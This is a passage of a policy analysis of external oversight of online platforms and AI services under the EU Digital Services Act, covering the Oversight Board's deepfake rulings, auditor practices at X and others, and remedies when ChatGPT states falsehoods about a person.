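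On 17 September the Board decided two cases from Facebook. One involved a video of a Labour councillor in Scotland apparently saying that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. She and another user reported the video and then appealed to Meta, but no human reviewed the post at either stage. When the Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rule and did not merit an AI label.

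The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) records a disagreement over what was wrong with the video. The majority ordered its removal as hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. A minority argued that the target was the councillor's supposed opinion, and that political speech deserves more protection. The minority has a point about the target. Under the majority's reasoning, a fake that gave the councillor an equally damaging but less hateful opinion could have stayed up with a label.

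The other video was a news interview with a young Muslim campaigner, altered so that she seemed to give diet advice while eating junk food. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company's rule against unwanted manipulated imagery did not cover invented conduct. The Board overturned the decision to leave the video up, and Meta said it would comply within seven days.

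The Board called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and made nine recommendations across the two cases (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). One was to prioritise AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). This would address a failure in both the Haifa and councillor cases, in which people reported a fake and nobody at Meta reviewed it.

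### What became of the advice to label instead of remove

The recommendation from the Biden case is the clearest example of Meta putting the Board's advice into practice. Meta began labelling more AI content in May 2024 and planned, from July, to stop removing videos solely for being manipulated. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, users saw "AI Info" labels on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram.

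The Board was only one influence on Meta's policy change. Meta had begun reviewing the policy in spring 2023, before the Biden video appeared or soon after, and it consulted more than 120 outside groups and experts. In its survey of over 23,000 people in 13 countries, 82% favoured warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they did not say. The Board's advice was also convenient for Meta, because software can add labels cheaply and labelling avoids accusations of censorship. The Board probably influenced the policy's details, particularly its extension to content showing invented actions, more than its overall direction.

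It is also hard to tell from these large numbers whether labels work. Facebook users saw the labels 380 billion times and clicked or otherwise acted on them 26 million times, or about once for every 15,000 views. People can notice a label without clicking on it, so the low rate does not prove that they ignored the labels. Meta also did not report what share of AI-generated content had a label, and outside tests have since found large gaps in labeling, especially on Instagram.

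The councillor's case showed a drawback of ending removals. Meta's old rule removed AI-made videos that would probably convince an average person that someone had said words they never said. The fake video might well have met that test, although the councillor's lips did not quite match the sound. Meta dropped the rule on the Board's advice, and two years later the Board had to rely on the hate speech rule to have the video removed. Labelling is a reasonable substitute for removal only if Meta applies the labels, and in practice it applies few. Partly for this reason, one group of members argued that the harm was serious enough to justify removing the video as misinformation.

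### How much of the advice Meta follows

Mansour writes that Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations "in full or in part". The Oversight Board's August 2025 table supports a much lower figure. The table covers recommendations on all subjects, not only AI.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented in full, with published evidence | 60 | 19% |
| Implemented in part, with published evidence | 47 | 15% |
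| In progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports it as done or as existing work, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Declined | 46 | 15% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

The Board could confirm full or partial implementation of only 107 of 315 recommendations, or 34%. The share rises to 49% if cases in which Meta offered no evidence are included, and to 77% if work in progress is also counted. Mansour gave the 75% figure some months later, but new work cannot explain the difference, because confirmed cases had grown by only 32 since the previous annual report. The 75% must include many recommendations that Meta had not finished implementing. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) uses an even looser measure, a commitment to "implementing or exploring" 80% of 326 recommendations.

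Even 107 confirmed changes is a considerable achievement for a body that cannot require Meta to make any of them. Some affect every user of a platform, whereas a dispute body's ruling usually affects one post. But a count of recommendations gives a reworded notification the same weight as a new labelling system. Meta also seems to have become less willing to follow recommendations on AI-generated content. It accepted all three from the Biden case but did not promise to carry out any of the seven from the Haifa case in full, though the later requests were more expensive.

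Meta cooperates more with the Board than with other outside reviewers. It answered all the Board's questions in the Haifa case, but it seldom sent Appeals Centre Europe the content in disputes about suspended accounts. The Board also publishes its reasoning, including dissents, so outsiders can argue with it.

The Board's main weakness is scale. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running through 2028*, reports just over 200 rulings since the Board was founded. The Board is also slow. Its Biden, Duterte, Haifa and councillor decisions came roughly eight to ten months after the posts, far longer than Appeals Centre Europe usually takes to decide a dispute. In Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025), Jan Penfrat of the digital rights network EDRi says that effective oversight "would have to be a lot bigger and a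 lot faster". The Board's defenders can reply that it was meant to set precedents, not to clear a backlog, but precedents help only if Meta applies them to later videos. After the Duterte ruling, Meta still argued that the Haifa video needed no label.

### Meta's money and the limits of the remit

Meta funds the Board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. According to the Oversight Board, these contributions are irrevocable and can be used only to support the Board, although the trust also gave Appeals Centre Europe its start-up grant. Dividing the $280 million total by 200 rulings gives about $1.4 million per ruling, a crude figure because the money also pays for policy advice and the trust may not have spent it all.

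An irrevocable trust stops Meta from taking money back after a ruling it dislikes, but the company can still refuse to add more. In 2024, Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the funding significantly, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Its sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases. A month later, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced that Meta had secured the Board's operations through 2028. The Board did not disclose the amount, and Tolomia reports that Meta had transferred only half of the money for 2028.

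The Board depends on Meta financially but still criticizes it openly. It called Meta's deepfake rules fundamentally inadequate less than four months after the announcement. Any effect of the funding may be subtler, for example if the Board chooses cases differently or favors recommendations that Meta is likely to accept. The 75% figure may be a small example, because it makes both the Board and Meta look good.

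Meta also controls which of its decisions the Board can review. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed several rules on hateful content, and the Board had no power to block either change. The Board responded in April with 17 recommendations (The Star, *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). Its remit has since grown to include a pilot on account-level penalties, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*.

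The Board's binding powers cover the moderation of posts and accounts, not what Meta's chatbot tells a user in private. It can only publish research and advice on generative AI products. In July 2026 it released a study suggesting that leading AI models, including one of Meta's Llama models, may restrict free expression. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that Meta had no role in the research. The Board is also preparing a white paper on chatbots for 13- to 17-year-olds.

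The Oversight Board would like to do similar work for other companies and has held preliminary talks with makers of generative AI. As of April 2026, Meta had declined to let it formalise such work, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. Other clients would make the Board less dependent on Meta's money, but each would presumably negotiate the Board's remit separately, and a company that disliked the terms could stay out.

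## Audits of the largest platforms and the auditor X replaced

The Oversight Board and the dispute bodies mostly judge individual posts. Every very large platform and search engine must also hire auditors each year to examine its systems, including the forms for reporting illegal content, the complaint procedure and the yearly assessment of systemic risks. ChatGPT will need an audit too, because the Commission designated it in August 2026. The audits cover online content in general and contain no separate conclusions about AI-generated content.

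### What the law asks of an auditor

Article 37 of the DSA requires the auditor to check whether the company complies with all its duties under the law's main chapter and with any codes of conduct it has signed under the DSA. The company must open its data and premises to the auditor, answer questions and refrain from influencing the result. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has a month to write an implementation report. It may refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures.

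A more detailed set of rules, which the Commission adopted in October 2023 as a delegated regulation, explains how to combine the conclusions. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, the accounting firm's 2025 audit of X, lists 75 requirements. If a company had an independent 3% chance of failing each of them, the chance of a negative overall opinion would be

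1 − 0.97⁷⁵ ≈ 90%.

The overall grade is therefore a poor measure of how well a company behaves. According to Compact (2026), a magazine that covers IT auditing, every first-year audit except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, and 19 of 23 services received negative opinions in the second year. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative, especially those on systemic risks. Under the delegated regulation, auditors must examine whether a company identified these risks diligently and whether its measures against them are reasonable, proportionate and effective. They must test algorithms if they have reasonable doubts about compliance, and may do so even without such doubts.

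### How auditors gather evidence

Most of the audits follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than financial accounts. It aims at "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists five ways auditors collect evidence under the standard. An auditor could use them to check whether a platform answers people who report deepfakes.

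- Inspection: the auditor reads the written procedure and some past cases.
- Observation: the auditor watches a moderator handle a report.
- Inquiry: the auditor asks the manager how the process works.
- Confirmation: the auditor asks somebody outside the company, such as a trusted flagger, whether answers arrived.
- Re-performance: the auditor submits a report and sees what happens.

BDO names only inquiry, observation and inspection as its methods for testing X's controls. It does not mention confirmation or re-performance, the audit methods that depend least on what the company says about itself, and it consulted no third parties.

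Auditors decide how much to test by estimating risk. The usual model multiplies three probabilities:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Inherent risk is the chance that something goes wrong, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Duties with a higher inherent risk need more testing because the auditor can tolerate less detection risk. For example, if an auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and control risk is 50%, the auditor can tolerate a detection risk of 50% for a duty with an inherent risk of 20%, but only 12.5% for a duty with an inherent risk of 80%.

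BDO's ratings for X follow the opposite pattern. The firm rated detection risk as low for some simple duties, such as publishing contact details, but as medium for every duty with a high inherent risk. Taken at face value, these ratings mean that BDO accepted a greater chance of missing a fault where faults were more likely, though the labels are broad and BDO may have used them loosely.

The timing of the checks is a bigger problem for AI. ISAE 3000 grew out of financial auditing, where a control that works today will normally work tomorrow unless somebody changes it. The systems behind a social network change constantly, as engineers adjust them and the models learn from new data. In one extreme case, X left Grok's one-click image editing open to everyone for about eleven days before it began to restrict the feature. An auditor who inspected the platform on one random day that year would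 have had about a 3% chance of catching this. Auditors can reduce the problem by requesting records of every change during the year, but then they depend on the company's records being complete.

### The first audits

The first 19 audits appeared in late 2024. Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* that EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, carried out 17 of them. On the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, most conclusions were positive or positive with comments. Four services received disclaimers of opinion, and only X received negative conclusions.

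The favourable conclusions mostly concerned procedure. Auditors checked that a company had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a measure, but they seldom asked whether the company had found the right risks. At AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, auditors recommended clearer rules on when to assess a new feature before launch, but did not identify any launch that should have been assessed. The Commission is now asking X whether Grok should have been.

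Companies also supplied many of the definitions that auditors used. Holznagel notes in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY's contract with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation" and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook defined this as at least seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours in the country concerned. EY did not say whether seven was too many. Publishing such definitions is one of the audits' benefits, since outsiders can now criticise them.

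BDO's audit of X contains a more circular example. The DSA requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", and the definition BDO used for this was enforcement "in accordance with X's policies". A platform that faithfully followed bad policies would pass, so on this requirement X was audited against a standard it set itself.

The auditors' approach is partly defensible because the DSA's duties are vague, nobody had audited them before, and the delegated regulation requires auditors to take account of the company's benchmarks. Holznagel argues that benchmarks can help measure compliance but cannot replace the law, because an auditor would otherwise check whether a company obeys its own reading of the DSA. He is right about the purpose of Article 37, but a Commission guide to the disputed terms would help more than asking accountants to interpret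 the law more boldly.

Algorithms received even less attention. In its audit of YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording elsewhere. The auditors therefore made little use of their legal right to data that outside testers struggle to obtain.

### Why auditors withhold conclusions

The audits have the largest gaps where the Commission is already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including those on reporting illegal content and on systemic risks, and KPMG skipped six of TikTok's. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors that in many cases they should refrain from judging an obligation under investigation.

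Their stated reason is that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. EY wrote that an investigation might reveal "potentially significant contrary evidence" about a platform's compliance. Albert suspects that fear of liability also plays a part, because a client or regulator could later hold a mistaken audit opinion against the auditor.

Events at X show why an auditor might worry about being contradicted by the Commission. BDO withheld its conclusions on ten requirements that the Commission was investigating. Five of them covered the three breaches for which the Commission fined X a few months later. If BDO had found X compliant with those five, the Commission's decision would have contradicted its opinion.

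Holznagel answers that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. A company can redact sensitive material from the public version, so confidentiality is no reason to skip the audit. EY also could not blame a lack of cooperation, because it wrote that Facebook had "cooperated fully". The auditors' best legal argument is probably Article 37(5), which requires an explanation when an auditor was "unable to audit" something. But that provision does not settle whether someone else's investigation makes an audit impossible.

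The argument from unseen evidence also applies mainly to findings of compliance. If the Commission might have proof of a violation, an auditor has a reason to hesitate before finding the company compliant. An auditor who has already found a violation in the company's own files has much less reason to hesitate, because further proof would only support that finding. The argument can therefore justify withholding some findings of compliance, but it can't justify refusing to examine the available evidence.

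The Commission tends to investigate the most serious suspected failures, so auditors who follow the industry's advice say least about the most important subjects. An investigation followed by an appeal can last for years. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally told auditors whether it accepted this practice.

### Four platforms compared

Solarova and colleagues examined how auditors in the first round checked whether YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met three duties. The duties concern recommendations and advertising, not AI-generated content, but they involve AI systems that auditors cannot judge from paperwork alone.

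| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change their recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to find | Could not establish whether the settings worked throughout the period |
| No advertising to minors based on profiling | Found that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows known minors no advertisements | Left the detection of users' ages unexamined because of a disclaimer |
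| No advertising based on sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Relied on a contract that made others responsible for the data | Tested a filter that blocks forbidden keywords |

EY used a much weaker test of recommendation settings at Meta's platforms than at YouTube. Showing that a setting is easy to find does not show that it works. KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence and reached a negative conclusion, while EY reached positive conclusions on weaker or undisclosed evidence. This gives auditors a bad incentive, because disclosing a test's limits makes the client look worse than omitting them.

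The comparison is limited because the researchers read only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe further tests. The researchers also could not check whether the auditors did what they described. Still, if the important tests are all in confidential annexes, the public has little reason to rely on the published conclusions.

### Audits with simulated users

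Solarova and colleagues propose adding algorithmic audits, in which researchers create artificial users and record how the platform treats them. In their example, one group of accounts has stated ages of 14 to 17 and another 18 to 25. Both groups have the same mix of interests, such as gaming or fitness, and watch matching videos to build up a history. Software then uses each account for up to an hour a day over 20 days and counts the advertisements that match the account's interests. If the platform does not show the younger group significantly fewer matching advertisements than the older group, the researchers would conclude that it is profiling minors.

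The method observes what a system does over several weeks, which a document check cannot. But that last step is statistically unsafe. Suppose a platform obeys the law, and 20% of the advertisements shown to minors match their interests by chance, compared with 30% for adults whom it profiles. With 100 advertisements in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.2 × 0.8/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.06.

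The true difference of ten percentage points is then about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two. A typical test would find no significant difference, and the auditor would wrongly accuse the platform. With 500 advertisements in each group, the difference is about 3.7 standard errors, and the test would usually detect it. A better design would compare the advertisements that match each minor's interests with those shown to a minor with different interests, because if the platform does not profile minors, their interests should not affect which advertisements they see, whatever adults see.

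Solarova and colleagues acknowledge practical problems too. Each platform needs its own software, artificial users behave less naturally than people, and other researchers have had trouble replicating earlier studies of this kind. The method also cannot show whether qualified staff handle complaints or whether a company keeps its risk documents. The researchers therefore want it to supplement conventional audits.

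This approach could be adapted to AI-generated content fairly easily. An auditor could send an image generator the same set of prompts every week, including requests to undress a consenting adult volunteer, and record which ones it refuses. The auditor could also post AI-made videos from another set of accounts and check whether they are labelled. Weekly tests would probably have caught the change in Grok within days. The auditor would need legal clearance for prompts that might produce illegal images, and would have to keep the company from recognising the test accounts.

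### X replaces its auditor

X was the exception in the first round of audits. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, is not one of the Big Four and did not follow the European Contact Group's advice. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its duties on systemic risks, but FTI still judged X's compliance with those duties. It wrote that it had "not seen evidence" that X's risk assessments were robust and effective.

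According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that a separate assessment of data risks existed, but did not produce it. X also had a policy of leaving some borderline posts online while limiting their reach. It counted this policy only as a protection against harm, and FTI thought it should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created risks.

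X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks. It argued that the law was still uncertain, that the Commission was investigating and that FTI's view might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. This argument has some merit, because a company could waste money changing its procedures to suit an auditor if the regulator later demanded something else. But the Commission was unlikely to object if X produced the missing data assessment.

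X then hired BDO for the second round of audits. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, so X could expect the firm to withhold conclusions on matters under investigation.

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Examine what drives systemic risks | Negative | No conclusion |
| Reduce systemic risks | Negative | No conclusion |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | No conclusion, because FTI could not verify that X had kept them | Positive |

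BDO gave a negative overall opinion, but only because of the ten requirements it had not tested. It wrote that the opinion would otherwise have been "Positive with comments". BDO gave favourable conclusions on all of the other 65 requirements, although for 14 of them it found no cases to test and looked only at how X had designed its procedures.

Some of those conclusions are hard to accept as they stand. BDO found that X had not suspended a single user under the DSA's rule on people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, yet its conclusion was "positive with comments". X may have suspended such people under its own terms instead, or it may have failed to apply the rule, and the public text does not show which. BDO also gave a positive conclusion on the clarity of X's terms of service, even though it wrote that X "partially complied". This inconsistency may be a drafting mistake.

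BDO made no recommendations on the 14 duties for which its conclusion was positive with comments, although Article 37 requires recommendations when an opinion is not simply positive. It also concluded that X had responded properly to the previous audit. X probably had, formally, because the law lets a company refuse recommendations if it explains why. But a reader of the second audit would not learn that X had rejected FTI's advice on systemic risks.

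### Grok in X's 2025 audit

The public version of BDO's report, in which X redacted some details, does not mention Grok. The report covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, so BDO could not have examined the one-click editing that X introduced in December 2025. BDO could still have noticed, as Vergnolle later did, that X had left Grok out of its risk reports.

The ten requirements on which BDO gave no conclusion included the duty to assess systemic risks. BDO also states in the report that there were "No changes to the systems and functionalities audited" during the whole ten-month period. That may be literally correct if BDO and X treated Grok as a separate product, but it is still surprising for a social network, and BDO does not explain it in the report.

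BDO did reach a positive conclusion on the protection of minors, after referring to X's 2023 risk assessment and checking that X removed users under 13 and kept unsuitable advertisements away from those under 18. Like X's own risk reports, these checks did not cover adults who make sexual pictures of children.

Keeping FTI might not have prevented any of this. Its known criticisms concerned recommendations, moderation, advertising and data, and nothing suggests that it had warned about Grok's images. But FTI had found X's risk assessment inadequate, and a follow-up audit by the same firm would have had to check whether X had fixed it.

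### The audits of late 2026

Companies published many of the third-round reports in late 2026, though some were still missing on 1 December. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that generative AI now features throughout the risk assessments. X's new report acknowledges that AI can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. It mostly treats this as a danger from content made elsewhere, even though Grok's account posted millions of sexualised images on X in the year the report covers.

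In its report, TikTok said it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated from April 2025 to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell what share of the AI-generated videos on TikTok this was. It would be nearly all of them if TikTok hosted 80 million, but only about a quarter if it hosted 300 million. An auditor with access to TikTok's data could estimate the share by checking a random sample of unlabelled videos.

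The third round should also cover the period when Grok's images flooded X, the worst known failure of an AI tool on a very large platform. But the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's risk assessment in January 2026. If X's auditor follows the 2025 practice, it will again give no conclusion on that assessment.

According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, auditors must now also check whether services that have signed the Code of Conduct on Disinformation are meeting their commitments under it. However, it is easier to verify that a service has adopted a promised policy than to measure the policy's effect.

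### Who pays the auditor

Albert asks whether "audit capture" has already happened under the DSA. Of the 19 services that had completed two rounds of audits by the end of 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. X's change looks like an attempt to escape criticism, but a change alone doesn't prove that, because other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically to keep the auditors independent.

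Other evidence suggests that auditors do not simply give paying clients the results they want. FTI criticised X even though X paid it. Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor, and in 2026 FTI rated the platform non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The Big Four have also given their clients negative conclusions, though rarely on systemic risks. BDO's silence followed industry advice that applies to every client, and fear of liability would explain it just as well as a wish to please X.

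A subtler kind of capture fits the evidence better. X did not need to influence BDO's work if it could choose a firm whose policy already suited it. The other auditors could see that FTI had lost a client after a critical report. It is impossible to tell from the published audits whether this made any of them more cautious, because nobody knows what they would have written if someone else had hired and paid them.

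An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested that in a different industry. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories. They left about half under the old system and changed three things for the rest.

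- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the factory.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings proved accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The true share, based on the repeat measurements, was 59%. The auditors therefore missed at least 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%, even if every factory they reported was over the limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as honest error.

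Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference rather than better auditors.

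### What would carry over to platforms

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that the way a company hires and pays its auditor can corrupt an audit, but it does not show that DSA audits are equally corrupt. The auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers, while the main complaint about DSA auditors is that they give no conclusion, or accept the client's definitions and then apply them correctly.

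Random assignment would have stopped X from picking a more convenient firm, but it would not have guaranteed a conclusion on systemic risks, since most of the firms doing this work follow the same advice on investigations. X might have drawn KPMG instead of BDO. The Commission would also have to reject that advice, or at least require auditors to publish their findings without a final opinion.

Central payment is easy to administer, because the Commission already collects a yearly fee from very large services and could collect audit costs the same way. Auditors would no longer have reason to fear losing their next contract with a particular platform. But large accounting firms might still hope to sell that platform other services later, because the DSA's ban covers only related services in the twelve months before and after the audit. A public body that assigns auditors could also face political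 pressure, especially when foreign governments threaten the EU over its treatment of their companies.

Repeat checks are the hardest part of the Gujarat approach to transfer. An engineer there could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. Some DSA duties allow something similar. A second firm can submit 500 reports of illegal content and count the confirmations, post the same AI-generated videos and count the labels, or run the same prompts through an image generator. A large discrepancy would need an explanation. Repeat checks might also deter auditors from fabricating evidence. Albert reports that a British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in November 2025 over faked audit evidence, in a case unrelated to X.

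Nobody has an agreed measure of whether a platform assessed its systemic risks diligently. Two honest auditors may read the same risk report and disagree, so a different second opinion does not show that the first auditor was lenient. Suppose honest auditors disagree with a second reviewer on 30% of such judgements and a lenient auditor on 40%. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about

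(2 ÷ 0.1)² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 84 judgements.

Each audit contains about three central judgements on systemic risk, so a regulator would have to repeat 28 of a single firm's audits, but the second round had only 23 audits in total.

The trial in Gujarat also introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so it cannot show how well the first two would work without the third. For systemic risks, the EU would therefore be adopting the two measures that are easy to copy and hoping that they work without repeat checks. They are probably still worth trying, because they remove an obvious conflict of interest at modest cost. But the first step should be to turn as much of the vague duty as possible into repeatable tests, such as measuring how often an image generator produces forbidden pictures.

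The Commission has already gone further than Article 37 in one case. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* describes an external audit of the changes that X promised after its fine. X must improve its advertising archive and give researchers better access to public data. It must also carry out all of the auditor's recommendations and cannot reject them as it did FTI's. The Commission accepted the plan even though, according to *La Comisión acepta el plan de acción de X*, the national coordinators had said through the European Board for Digital Services that the audit measures were insufficient.

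Those promises are fairly easy to check. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, attribute €40 million of the €120 million fine to X's failures on data access for researchers. Several research teams could apply for data, record how long X takes to answer, and compare their results with the auditor's.

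## Outside scrutiny of companies that generate the content

The services in the first three rounds of DSA audits mostly carry what other people post or sell, whereas OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's answers. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier. The designation will give auditors and researchers new rights, but it will do very little for a person whom ChatGPT describes falsely.

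### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

About 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's web search each month, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). That is roughly three and a half times the DSA threshold of 45 million. OpenAI had already reported 120.4 million by October 2025, so the Commission's delay in designating ChatGPT probably had more to do with the legal definition than with the number of users.

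The DSA defines a search engine as an "intermediary service" that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". The Commission concluded that ChatGPT meets this definition as a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web", according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for the same result in February, noting that the definition does not require a list of links.

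That reading of "any format" is convincing. The word "intermediary" is harder to apply because it suggests a company that handles other people's information. Verfassungsblog treats ChatGPT as a hosting service because it stores users' feedback to personalise results. But storing what users typed does not make the model's answer their information. Slaughter and May, a law firm, attributes the long debate to the DSA predating mainstream conversational AI. A court might accept that ChatGPT is an intermediary when it finds and summarises web pages, but not when it answers from its training alone. Amazon and Zalando have both challenged their designations in court. OpenAI had not publicly contested its own when The Next Web published *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

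It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, since many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the designation decision does not appear to separate search from chat. They argue that even if the designation formally covers only search, the chat function may be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. X's critics use the same phrase to argue that X's risk reports should cover Grok, so the Commission's decision on Grok could also settle part of the question for ChatGPT.

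The new duties apply four months after the Commission notifies a company. PPC Land (2026) therefore gives the end of December 2026 as the deadline, and Pinsent Masons gives January 2027. The Next Web gives the end of November, but that would be only three months after notification.

### The checks that come with the designation

The DSA ties each outside check to a type of service, and only some of those types include search engines.

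| Outside check | Services that must accept it | Does it cover ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit (Article 37) | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes |
| Data access for researchers (Article 40) | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes |
| Notices of illegal content (Article 16) | Hosting services | Uncertain |
| Complaints and dispute bodies (Articles 20 and 21) | Online platforms | Probably not |
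| Priority for trusted flaggers (Article 22) | Online platforms | Probably not |

ChatGPT is probably not an online platform under the DSA, because it normally shows an answer only to the person who asked. Publishing a conversation through a shared link is closer to posting on a platform, but the DSA's definition excludes services for which this is a minor, ancillary feature. OpenAI could still work with outsiders voluntarily. Article 35 lists cooperating with trusted flaggers and carrying out dispute bodies' decisions among the measures that very large platforms and search engines may take against systemic risks.

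ChatGPT's first audit would appear in spring 2028 if it follows the timetable of the first very large services, which came under these duties in August 2023 and published their audits in late 2024. OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor, as other companies do. The auditor will have to judge a product that changes with every model update. Slaughter and May notes that OpenAI will have little guidance when it assesses the risks of new features.

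Researchers may get useful evidence sooner. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the DSA's right to publicly accessible data will extend to ChatGPT's interface. This access may be less useful than on a social network, because most conversations are private. Vetted researchers' access to internal data is more promising. AlgorithmWatch already uses it to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI for data on how often people report false statements about themselves and what the company does about them.

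### A false answer about one person

Suppose an architect in Lyon loses a commission because ChatGPT falsely told the client that a court had convicted her of fraud. She finds out only because the client mentions it.

On a social network, she could look up the post, copy its address and report it. This answer exists only in the client's account, and the same question may produce a different answer next time. If ChatGPT makes the false claim in 2% of its answers about her, and she asks 20 times, the chance that she sees it at least once is

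1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

She would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of reproducing the claim. OpenAI could try in good faith to reproduce it and fail, while one client in fifty keeps reading it. Checking a fix takes just as much work, because a few answers without the claim are very weak evidence that the fix worked.

Her options depend on where the claim came from. If ChatGPT found it on a website and cited the page, she can send a notice to the company that hosts the page. If the site is an online platform, she can also use its complaint system and a dispute body. If the model invented the claim, there is no page to take down. She could try an Article 16 notice to OpenAI, which stores the client's conversation, but the company could reply that it is not hosting content provided by a user. Even a successful notice would remove only one stored answer and would not change what the model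 writes next.

Her other remedies mostly come from older law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, she can ask OpenAI to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, and the company normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Correction is also technically difficult, because a language model has no entry under her name that an employee could edit. OpenAI could have the model search the web before it discusses a person, or it could block her name. Blocking the name would also hide accurate information and affect anyone who shares it.

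In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about people, and it had stopped repeating the story. noyb filed the complaint anyway because the false data might still be inside the model. Web search had solved the man's most urgent problem, but that fix works only while the search is switched on and finds accurate pages.

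The architect can also sue for defamation. The poor fit of the DSA may help her, because its exemption for hosts probably does not protect OpenAI's own output. But a lawsuit is slow and expensive, and the outcome depends on national law. In the US state of Georgia, a radio host sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and ChatGPT carried warnings about errors. The architect's client did believe what ChatGPT said about her, which would make her case stronger on that point.

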